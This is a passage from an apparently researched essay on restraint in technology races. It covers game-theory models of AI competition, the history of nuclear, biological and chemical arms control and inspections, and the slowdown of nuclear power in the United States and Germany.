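When that risk is low, two firms that start level with safety research won't keep to a safe pace. When it is moderate, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable. When it is high, keeping to a safe pace is stable but always racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, since firms give up less growth by waiting for it. Secrecy makes restraint harder at moderate risk, because a firm that can hide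 its best models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Quick detection doesn't always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers two firms that can each stop only once and fear that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster news encourages a firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will notice and follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing on until it learns that its rival has stopped.

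In one worked example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. The firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, or less than about 0.6, but not in between. Such low trust is enough only because the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology. But the result suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement less stable, while a large one would help.

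More competitors usually make the problem worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though each expects a loss, on average, from succeeding. This can make sense because a firm that drops out still faces the danger from everyone else's work.

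Companies can also go too fast for reasons other than rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the wish to beat competitors from impatience and from the fact that others bear part of the danger. An agreement among competitors directly addresses only the first of these, and a company with no competitors might still go faster than the public would like.

All these models treat each company or country as a single decision-maker, which leaves out engineers who resign, legislatures that refuse money and elections that replace governments. They also treat the chance of disaster as something the players can calculate, although people disagree widely about it. Abraham and colleagues add that a country that comes second may be able to copy the winner cheaply, which would weaken the reason to race, and that small accidents caused by haste could turn the public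 against the technology. The models can show which facts would make restraint stable, but finding out whether those facts hold requires other evidence.

### Races against imagined rivals

The models also assume that the other side is actually racing. In an assurance game, a mistaken belief that it is can be enough to start a race. At the 50% and 60% risk figures, a country that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will race alone, creating a 50% chance of disaster where there was none and giving its rival a good reason to join in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to the prisoner's dilemma view of AI. A payoff table holds the opponent's choice fixed, but in practice one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

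Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, describes two such sprints in *Are you really in a race?*. In a 1939 letter that the physicist Leo Szilárd helped write, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drew many scientists into the Manhattan Project. But Germany decided against a comparable project in 1942, three years before the Americans tested their bomb. By late 1944 some people at Los Alamos were fairly sure that the Germans had given up. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, asked to leave, but very few of his colleagues did.

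Between 1957 and 1962, many American officials and analysts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to close this "missile gap". According to Belfield, the Soviet leadership had decided against a large build-up in 1958. By 1961, American satellites had found only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles. Belfield concludes that the main effect of both this sprint and the other one Belfield examines was that one country sped up a dangerous technology by itself.

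The scientists of 1939 acted reasonably, though. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin only months before, and nobody outside Germany could rule out a bomb project. If losing would be terrible enough, it can be right to race even on a fairly small chance that the rival is racing. The stronger criticism is that most of the scientists carried on after the threat of a German bomb had gone. By then the project had a huge budget, thousands of staff and new purposes.

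Two American examples from about twenty years are too few to show how often such fears are wrong, and governments also underestimate their rivals. American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and Christian Ruhl write that history shows fears of a race "can be overblown and costly", and urge officials to examine each claim dispassionately. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that doesn't suit the dangers a state actually faces. One reason for caution is that the armed services and companies that would receive the money for a build-up have an interest in believing that a race is on.

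Competitors in AI are easier to observe than a secret wartime laboratory because they regularly release their models, but it is harder to tell what each is trying to achieve. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building frontier models, while China may put more emphasis on getting models widely used once somebody has built them. If so, the two countries are competing, but not necessarily for the same goal.

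## When have states limited or given up weapons?

Weapons are a hard test of whether rivals can hold back together, because a state that gives one up could lose a war to a state that keeps it. Governments have still agreed at various times not to build a weapon, to limit how many they own, to stop it spreading, or not to use it in battle. We can compare these cases by how useful the weapon was, whether each side could check that the others were complying, how many parties mattered, and what happened in the end.

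Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states have nearly always armed without agreed limits, even though two rivals would both save money if they agreed to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons.

### Nuclear weapons

When Baruch presented his plan in 1946, the bomb had just destroyed two cities, so its value was obvious. In practice only two countries had to agree, but checking compliance would have meant letting foreign inspectors travel around the Soviet Union, one of the most closed countries in the world. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop work on its own. Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. By 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also had the bomb.

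Efforts to stop the bomb spreading further have gone better. In March 1963, when four countries had it, President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have it in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). Nine have it today. Kennedy was hoping for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what treaties achieved. Countries that took steps towards a bomb and then stopped are better evidence. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and most of them ended without a bomb. South Africa went further and dismantled six finished bombs around 1990.

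Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections, and the countries that already had them promise to work towards disarmament. Inspection is easier because bomb material is hard to make. Coe and Vaynman explain that the plants that produce it are large, few and slow, whereas turning the finished material into a weapon is a small job that a state can disguise as a test of ordinary explosives.

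Many countries also had a substitute for their own bomb. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop when it found them working on weapons. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea did not trust any ally to protect them, and they built nuclear weapons. Much of the restraint therefore came from states that still had the safety they thought a bomb would provide.

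Limits on the number of warheads have a more mixed history. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. By January 2026 the total was 12,187, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook. That is a fall of 83%. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the vast majority of the reduction came in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended, although officials often credit recent treaties.

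Some cuts were made without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures about a week later, and neither side inspected the other's cuts. Both governments had far more warheads than they could use and unusually little fear that the other was about to attack. Players in an assurance game should cooperate under these conditions.

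The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. The number available for use has started to rise. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate it at 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, though Russia had stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges by 2023. President Putin offered to keep to the main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. President Trump turned down the offer, and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the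 Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, treats this as a wasted opportunity.

Rubio's demand has some logic, since China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. But SIPRI estimates that China has only about 620 warheads, and that even 1,000 would be about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. China has long refused three-way talks because its arsenal is so much smaller. Arms limits that two countries could once settle between themselves now involve three, and they disagree about what would be fair.

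Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to comply. Xi gave one hint of movement by not repeating China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). By early December, no negotiations on limits had begun. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also failed to agree on a final document, for the third review conference in a row.

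### Nuclear tests

A test ban makes new weapon designs harder to develop but lets states keep the weapons they have. States found it easiest to agree to ban the tests they could detect. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts how protests about health and the environment led to the 1963 treaty against explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Other countries could detect such tests from far away. They could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered only two or three. The negotiators left underground tests out, and the nuclear powers moved their testing below ground.

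The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. A 179th country recently ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). But it has never entered into force, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Most of the nuclear powers have observed the ban anyway. After more than 2,000 explosions, the five oldest nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the end of 1996. India and Pakistan stopped in 1998, and North Korea has not tested since 2017.

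That record is now disputed. In 2026, the United States alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, says the seismic data are inconclusive. The treaty would let inspectors visit the site at short notice, but it isn't in force, so nobody can settle the matter. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment by American scientists meant to make hidden tests easier to detect. "Decoupling" means setting off a bomb in a large underground space, so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

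Trump had already ordered the Department of War in 2025 to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein note in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, so the order might have meant nuclear explosions or only missile flights. A nuclear explosion would be the first American test of that kind since 1992. Countries have kept to the moratorium because others have too, and Kimball expects that other countries would respond to an American explosion with tests of their own.

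### Biological and chemical weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. American trials in the 1960s had suggested that these weapons worked and could infect people over large areas. But they act slowly, and the wind can carry them back to the side that used them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It stood to lose more than most countries if cheap weapons of mass killing became common, because they would help weak states against strong ones.

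The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, helped to oversee it, and then enlarged its own programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine developer. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President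 Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old facilities in 1991. Inspections might therefore have reassured Soviet officials as well as exposed Soviet cheating. But they would have been difficult to design, since a laboratory making a vaccine uses much the same equipment as one making a weapon. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would miss cheating while putting defence and commercial secrets at risk.

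States tried to ban poison gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. In 1899 they agreed not to fire projectiles filled with gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead. Both sides then used gas for the rest of the First World War, killing roughly 90,000 people. A 1925 agreement banned the use of gas in war but let countries keep stocks, and several powers said they would stop observing the agreement if an enemy broke it.

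The major armies of the Second World War mostly did not use gas against each other. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attribute this mainly to fear of reprisal, and note that Nazi Germany used gas extensively but never against powers that could retaliate with gas. Gas still had some military value, because even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and aim. But once both sides had masks and gas, it gave neither a decisive advantage.

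The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further than the biological one. It bans possession as well as use, and requires members to declare their stocks and to let inspectors watch the destruction and visit chemical plants. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. This is probably the best example of states getting rid of a weapon they had already built in large quantities.

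The Chemical Weapons Convention has not ended chemical attacks. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, handed over its declared stocks, and used chemical weapons again. Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks by 2017, but a nerve agent of Soviet design poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, and Britain held the Russian state responsible. Inspectors can watch a country burn thousands of tonnes of nerve agent and still miss a few grams it never declared. That is enough to kill people but too little to win a war, so imperfect inspections have still been enough to keep gas out of most armies' plans.

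### A ban in advance and a disputed one

In 1995 states agreed not to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable model, and the United States had several projects under way. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. They think the ban has lasted partly because armies give up so little under it. Soldiers may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy only briefly but do much the same job on the battlefield. The drafters also defined the banned weapon by its purpose, so later improvements in lasers did not make the definition obsolete.

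Tokugawa Japan is a more famous but weaker example. Dafoe's account, in which the rulers paid gunmakers not to make guns, resembles a story that Noel Perrin popularised in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Many historians of Japan reject that story. The government did license gunmakers and restrict who could own a gun, but lords kept firearms in their armouries. David Howell, one of the critics, has shown that villagers owned large numbers of guns, which they used to scare off or kill the boar and deer that ate their crops. Japan mostly gave up improving guns and fighting with them, and it did so during a long peace.

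Even if Perrin's account were right, Japan would be a poor guide to restraint between rivals, because a single government ruled the gunmakers and could inspect them, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had no authority above them.

### Why inspections are hard to agree

Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state that wants a deal could prove its good faith by letting the other side look wherever it likes. But inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count, and may learn where the defences are weak, how the factories work, or where the country's leader sleeps. A workable deal therefore has to let inspectors see enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack.

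In their model, a state complies with a deal if it expects to lose at least as much as it gains by cheating. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to the state. A secret weapons effort would take resources worth 1, has a 10% chance of succeeding before the next check, and would bring a gain of 60 if it succeeded. Before counting the possible loss of the deal, cheating is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 on average. The state loses the deal if inspectors detect the effort before it succeeds, or if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known. If inspectors detect an unfinished effort with probability *t*, the chance of losing the deal is 0.1 + 0.9*t*. The state will comply if 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*) is at least 5, so *t* must be at least about 44%.

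Suppose that inspections with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. A deal is still possible if the detection rate is between 44% and 50%. But if the new weapon would bring a gain of 80, the required rate rises to 67%. No inspection is then both strict enough and safe enough, so the states can't reach a deal even though both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

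Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. But the United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so anyone who inspected it properly would have learned how to reach him.

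States have had more success limiting weapons when they could monitor each other from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could see it, whereas a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly armed it was. In 1964 a proposed freeze on American and Soviet nuclear delivery systems failed, but in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to the spy satellites that had become available in the meantime.

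Careful design can also limit the secrets that inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors could go anywhere at any time to check a ban on medium-range missiles, but then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without learning technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than vital secrets. Anyone checking whether states comply with limits on AI will face a similar design problem.

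These cases fit the theory well, but other explanations also fit some of them. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance against challenges from others, which helps explain when they wanted agreements. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order.

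States have destroyed chemical stockpiles, and both superpowers destroyed missiles under the 1987 treaty, so calling arms control impossible goes too far. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even hostile states can gain from a deal as long as each would quickly detect cheating and respond to it. Detection deters cheating only if governments are willing to act on it, and here the sceptics have a better argument. A paper from the American think tank NIPP (2026) contends that Washington tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the process. The 1987 treaty gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating it but did not withdraw until 2019.

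### When limits hold

Scharre and Lamberth divide the conditions for successfully limiting weapons into two groups. The first group affects whether states want a limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, including the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk of upsetting the political order. Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons but also far more useful, and armies have kept them.

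The second group is about whether a limit can work. States need to know exactly what the rule forbids, be able to obey it, and have some way to see whether others are obeying it. The rule must also need the agreement of only a few countries. Simple bans tend to outlast complicated rules. In the 1930s states tried to allow submarines and bombers while restricting whom they could attack, and the restrictions collapsed once war began. But the detailed treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for years, probably because they involved only two parties and applied in peacetime.

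| Case | Military value | Could others check? | Parties that mattered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | Only from inside a closed country | Two | No agreement |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very high, but many states had a protector | Mostly, at plants making bomb material | Dozens | Nine nuclear states |
| American and Russian long-range weapons | High, but extra warheads added little | Yes, by satellite and inspection | Two, and now China | Deep cuts, then no treaty |
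| Nuclear tests | Moderate for states with proven designs | Yes, except for very small explosions | Fewer than ten | No confirmed test since 2017 |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for nuclear states | No | Mainly two | One side stopped, the other expanded |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Mostly, with inspectors | Dozens | Declared stocks destroyed, some later attacks |
| Blinding lasers | Low, given the alternatives | Partly | A few | No wide use |

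The table suggests that checking compliance matters most when a weapon is valuable. Nobody was greatly tempted to break the laser ban, even though there was no good way to verify it. The Soviet Union evidently thought germ weapons were worth having, and it could build them unseen. Seven cases can't establish a rule, though, and military value is partly judged afterwards. Gas, for example, looks less useful today because armies have gone without it for so long.

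Scharre and Lamberth find that whether an arms control agreement is legally binding has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds. States have broken binding treaties in wartime, but the superpowers kept to an informal understanding and largely refrained from pursuing anti-satellite weapons. Scharre and Lamberth also warn that it is hard to regulate a weapon before anyone knows how it will work, which is why the treaty drafters of 1899 banned gas shells but overlooked gas cylinders.

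### Giving up a decisive weapon before anyone has it

Most successful efforts limit how many weapons states own, how far those weapons spread, or how armies use them. In nearly all of these cases, someone already had the weapon. Bans agreed in advance mostly cover things that had little military value at the time, such as blinding lasers or bases on the Moon. It is much harder to find a case in which rivals each thought a weapon could decide a war and gave it up before either had built it.

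The hydrogen bomb was nearly such a case. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government not to develop it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to proceed. They thought this could work without inspectors, because a rival would have to test the bomb and other countries would probably detect the explosion. By the standards of Scharre and Lamberth, the proposal was promising, with a simple rule, two main parties and a visible violation. But the weapon was too valuable, and President Truman ordered work to continue in January 1950 without putting the idea to Moscow. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in 1955.

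Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted such a pledge, and Soviet scientists were already working on the problem. The case is therefore better evidence of how little governments have tried this kind of restraint than of whether it can succeed.

Luck also shaped this record. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. When anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, a city of over a million people, the wind carried it away from most of the city. Coe and Vaynman note that investigators discovered hidden parts of Iraq's nuclear programme and most of its biological one only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. It was also lucky that bomb material is hard to make. If anyone could produce it in a small workshop, inspectors would have had little to look for.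 A full-scale nuclear war would have left far fewer people to study what went wrong, so the history that survives probably makes restraint look safer than it was.

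## What happened when societies slowed or redirected energy technology?

Governments have limited nuclear weapons mostly through treaties, but civilian nuclear power slowed without one. From the late 1970s, several rich democracies started building almost no new reactors, although the technology worked and their electricity use was rising. This is probably the clearest case of rich democracies holding back a civilian technology they knew how to build, though people still disagree about how much of the slowdown was a choice and how much was due to cost.

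### How the United States stopped building reactors

Uranium fuel is cheap, so most of the cost of nuclear power is in building the station. That makes delay very expensive, because the owner pays interest for years before selling any electricity. At 8%, interest adds about 22% to evenly spread construction spending if the work takes five years and about 51% if it takes ten.

American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, according to Jeffrey Heninger's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023). Regulators were adding safety rules throughout this period. Heninger thinks the rules that changed during construction did the most damage, because builders had to redo finished work. In 1971 a federal court ruled that regulators must fully review each plant's environmental effects, which lengthened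 licensing.

Opposition to nuclear power began locally. In the early 1960s protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. These groups never won a national ban, but they could challenge individual plants at hearings and in court, and each delay increased the interest owed on the plant.

Utilities were losing interest for other reasons too. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than they had planned for, and borrowing became more expensive. They eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973. Orders had already stopped by March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made things worse for plants already under construction, because regulators paused licensing and then demanded further changes.

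The Shoreham plant on Long Island had almost all of these problems. Its owner first expected to spend less than $100 million but spent about $6 billion. After Three Mile Island, regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each plant, and the county decided that no plan could get people off Long Island safely. The owner finished the reactor but never sold power from it commercially. The United States has completed only two reactors that it started after 1978, both at Vogtle in Georgia, where construction began in 2013.

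### Regulation or economics?

Heninger argues that American regulation made new reactors prohibitively expensive, and uses South Korea to estimate what they might have cost otherwise. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. If American nuclear electricity costs $150 per megawatt-hour and construction accounts for 80% of that, building at South Korean prices would cut the construction cost from $120 to $30 and the total to $60. Nuclear power would then have been cheaper than coal, which costs $70–160 on the same set of estimates, and about the same price as gas, which costs $40–70.

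That calculation attributes the whole gap between the two countries to regulation, although South Korea also has lower wages and has built similar reactors one after another. Couture and van de Wiel (2026), in *The Nuclear Renaissance*, put more weight on economics. They find that about nine in ten nuclear projects run over budget, and five Western projects started since 2000 exceeded their budgets by about 180% on average. Chinese reactors started between 2010 and 2020 finished about 45% later than planned, so delays also happen in countries without strong protest movements. France's government launched a huge nuclear programme in 1974 without a public or parliamentary debate, and its costs still rose, though by less than in the United States.

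Owners have also closed reactors years before their licences expired. In *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press that three American plants shut early between 2019 and 2022, largely because their electricity was too expensive. Because these plants were already built, new safety rules for construction can't explain the closures, which were mostly due to cheap gas and wind power.

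Regulation therefore better explains why American reactors became so expensive in the 1970s, and economics better explains why so few companies tried again later. But the economics depended partly on political choices, because power companies did not have to pay for most of the harm their coal and gas plants did. Charging for carbon dioxide at $51 a tonne, the American government's estimate of the damage it does, would add about $41 to the cost of a megawatt-hour of coal power and about $26 to one of gas power.

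To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger considers replacing coal with new reactors for a fifth of the country's electricity. The switch would save about $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing gas instead would prevent only about 2,000 deaths a year and save little money directly. These figures depend on reactors being much cheaper than any the country has built recently. The $16 billion is also only about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, which may help explain why politicians were willing to forgo the savings.

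Americans slowed nuclear power even though it kills far fewer people than the fuels it would have replaced. They also weren't making a considered response to the worst danger, which is that civilian nuclear technology can help a country make bombs. Heninger points out that this danger doesn't explain why countries that could already make bombs would avoid nuclear power. He is unsure whether activists set out to make reactors unaffordable or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built them. Evidently, a society can hold back a technology for decades without anyone having weighed the gravest risks and decided to do so.

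### What Germany's phase-out cost

Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors was much more deliberate. A coalition that included the Green Party had agreed around 2000 to close them by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government then allowed the newer ones to run into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and about 250,000 Germans joined protests in the following weeks. Merkel took eight older reactors offline almost at once, and by the end of May her government had decided to keep them closed and shut the other nine by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce.

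Germany closed the reactors for reasons other than their economics, so economists can treat the closures almost as an experiment. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant records to predict each plant's output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and available wind and solar power. They then compared two scenarios for the years after 2011, one with the closures and one without.

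Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) finds that this holds even after allowing for the faster growth of renewable energy, and that the effect lasted through 2019, when the data end. The published estimate of the cost to society is €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

An earlier version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), put the cost at about $12 billion a year. Heninger cites 1,100 extra deaths a year from this research, but that number accompanies the earlier, higher cost estimate and may be too high. He also cites an estimate that Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

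An average year is a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. If a major accident in Germany would cost €300 billion, the closures would have to remove a 1% annual chance of one to justify a cost of €3 billion a year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents of that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. On these figures, the phase-out makes sense only if German reactors were ten times as dangerous as the world average or an accident would cost ten times as much. Neither seems likely, although an estimate based on two accidents is uncertain.

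In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people remember Chernobyl, whose fallout reached Germany, whereas nobody can trace an individual death from lung disease to a particular coal plant. If so, a frightening accident can produce quick and lasting restraint without leading people to choose the safer technology.

### How long the restraint lasted

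Several countries are now undoing their decisions to give up nuclear power. Belgium's parliament passed a phase-out law in 2003 and scrapped it in 2025. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, closed their last reactor in 1990 and voted against it again in 2011, with 94% of voters opposed. In June 2026 Italy's lower house passed a bill to help bring it back. Taiwan finished its phase-out in 2025 and has already taken steps that may reverse it, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).

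The American government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart the three plants that closed early. Google and Microsoft have agreed to buy power from two of them for data centres, at premium prices. The third, Palisades in Michigan, began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused when a fuel assembly tilted. Its owner had started to dismantle the plant but had taken no irreversible steps. New reactor designs are also progressing. Young (2026) reported in November, in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, that a permit for the reactor company X-energy had raised hopes of a nuclear comeback, though costs were still high.

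So far the revival is mostly a change in policy. Reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, but construction began on only eleven new ones that year, nine in China and two in Russia, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from 17.5% in 1996 to 8.8%. Green (2026), in *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, calculates that production outside China is 14% lower than in 2006. Green campaigns against nuclear power, but the industry's association agrees that construction is far too slow to meet governments' targets.

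Political restraint on nuclear power lasted between about one year and four decades, and weakened when countries wanted more electricity and trusted foreign fuel supplies less. Its effects can outlast the laws because engineers retire and suppliers close. Reactors in the West now take about three times as long to build as they did in the 1960s, and a country that returns to nuclear power can wait well over a decade for its first new plant.

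AI might be harder than nuclear power to hold back for decades. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay that draws on the nuclear case, argues that ordinary regulation could stop AI for that long without a world police state. One reader replied that AI brings benefits much sooner than a reactor does, so politicians would find strict rules harder to support. That seems right, because a government that discourages reactors gives up benefits that would have arrived ten years later, when somebody else is in office.

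### Steering research with taxes and subsidies

Governments have also tried to change which energy technologies improve fastest. The economic theory behind this is called directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues, models an economy with clean and dirty technologies, where researchers work on whichever promises more profit. When the two can do much the same job, researchers prefer the more advanced one because it has a larger market and more to build on, and their work advances it further.

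In a simplified example, suppose dirty technology has a quality of 100 and clean technology a quality of 50, and a year's research improves either by 10%. Researchers gain 10 points by working on dirty technology and only 5 by working on clean technology, so they all choose dirty technology and the gap grows. If a subsidy more than doubles the reward for clean research, they switch, and clean technology catches up in about eight years. The government can then end the subsidy, because researchers will choose clean technology anyway. If the government waits to introduce the subsidy until dirty technology has reached 200, catching up takes about fifteen years.

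The case for acting early and temporarily depends on how well clean technology can replace dirty technology. Acemoglu and his colleagues found that if clean technology is only a weak substitute, the government must intervene permanently. If the economy needs both together, only an end to growth will prevent an environmental disaster.

Philippe Aghion, one of the four, tested part of the theory on the car industry with another group of economists in 2016. They collected about 6,400 patents on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 18,700 on combustion engines, held by some 3,400 companies and individual inventors. Fuel taxes differ between countries, so companies faced different fuel prices depending on their main markets. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer patents on combustion engines.

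Companies that had already patented clean technology were also more likely to patent more of it, as were companies whose inventors worked near others in the field. The same was true of combustion engines. The theory predicts this self-reinforcing pattern, which slows a change of direction. The economists estimated that fuel prices would have had to rise by 40% from their 2005 level for the stock of clean inventions to overtake the dirty stock in about fifteen years. Because the study measures patents rather than car sales, it is better evidence about what companies research than about how fast an industry changes.

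### How solar power became cheap

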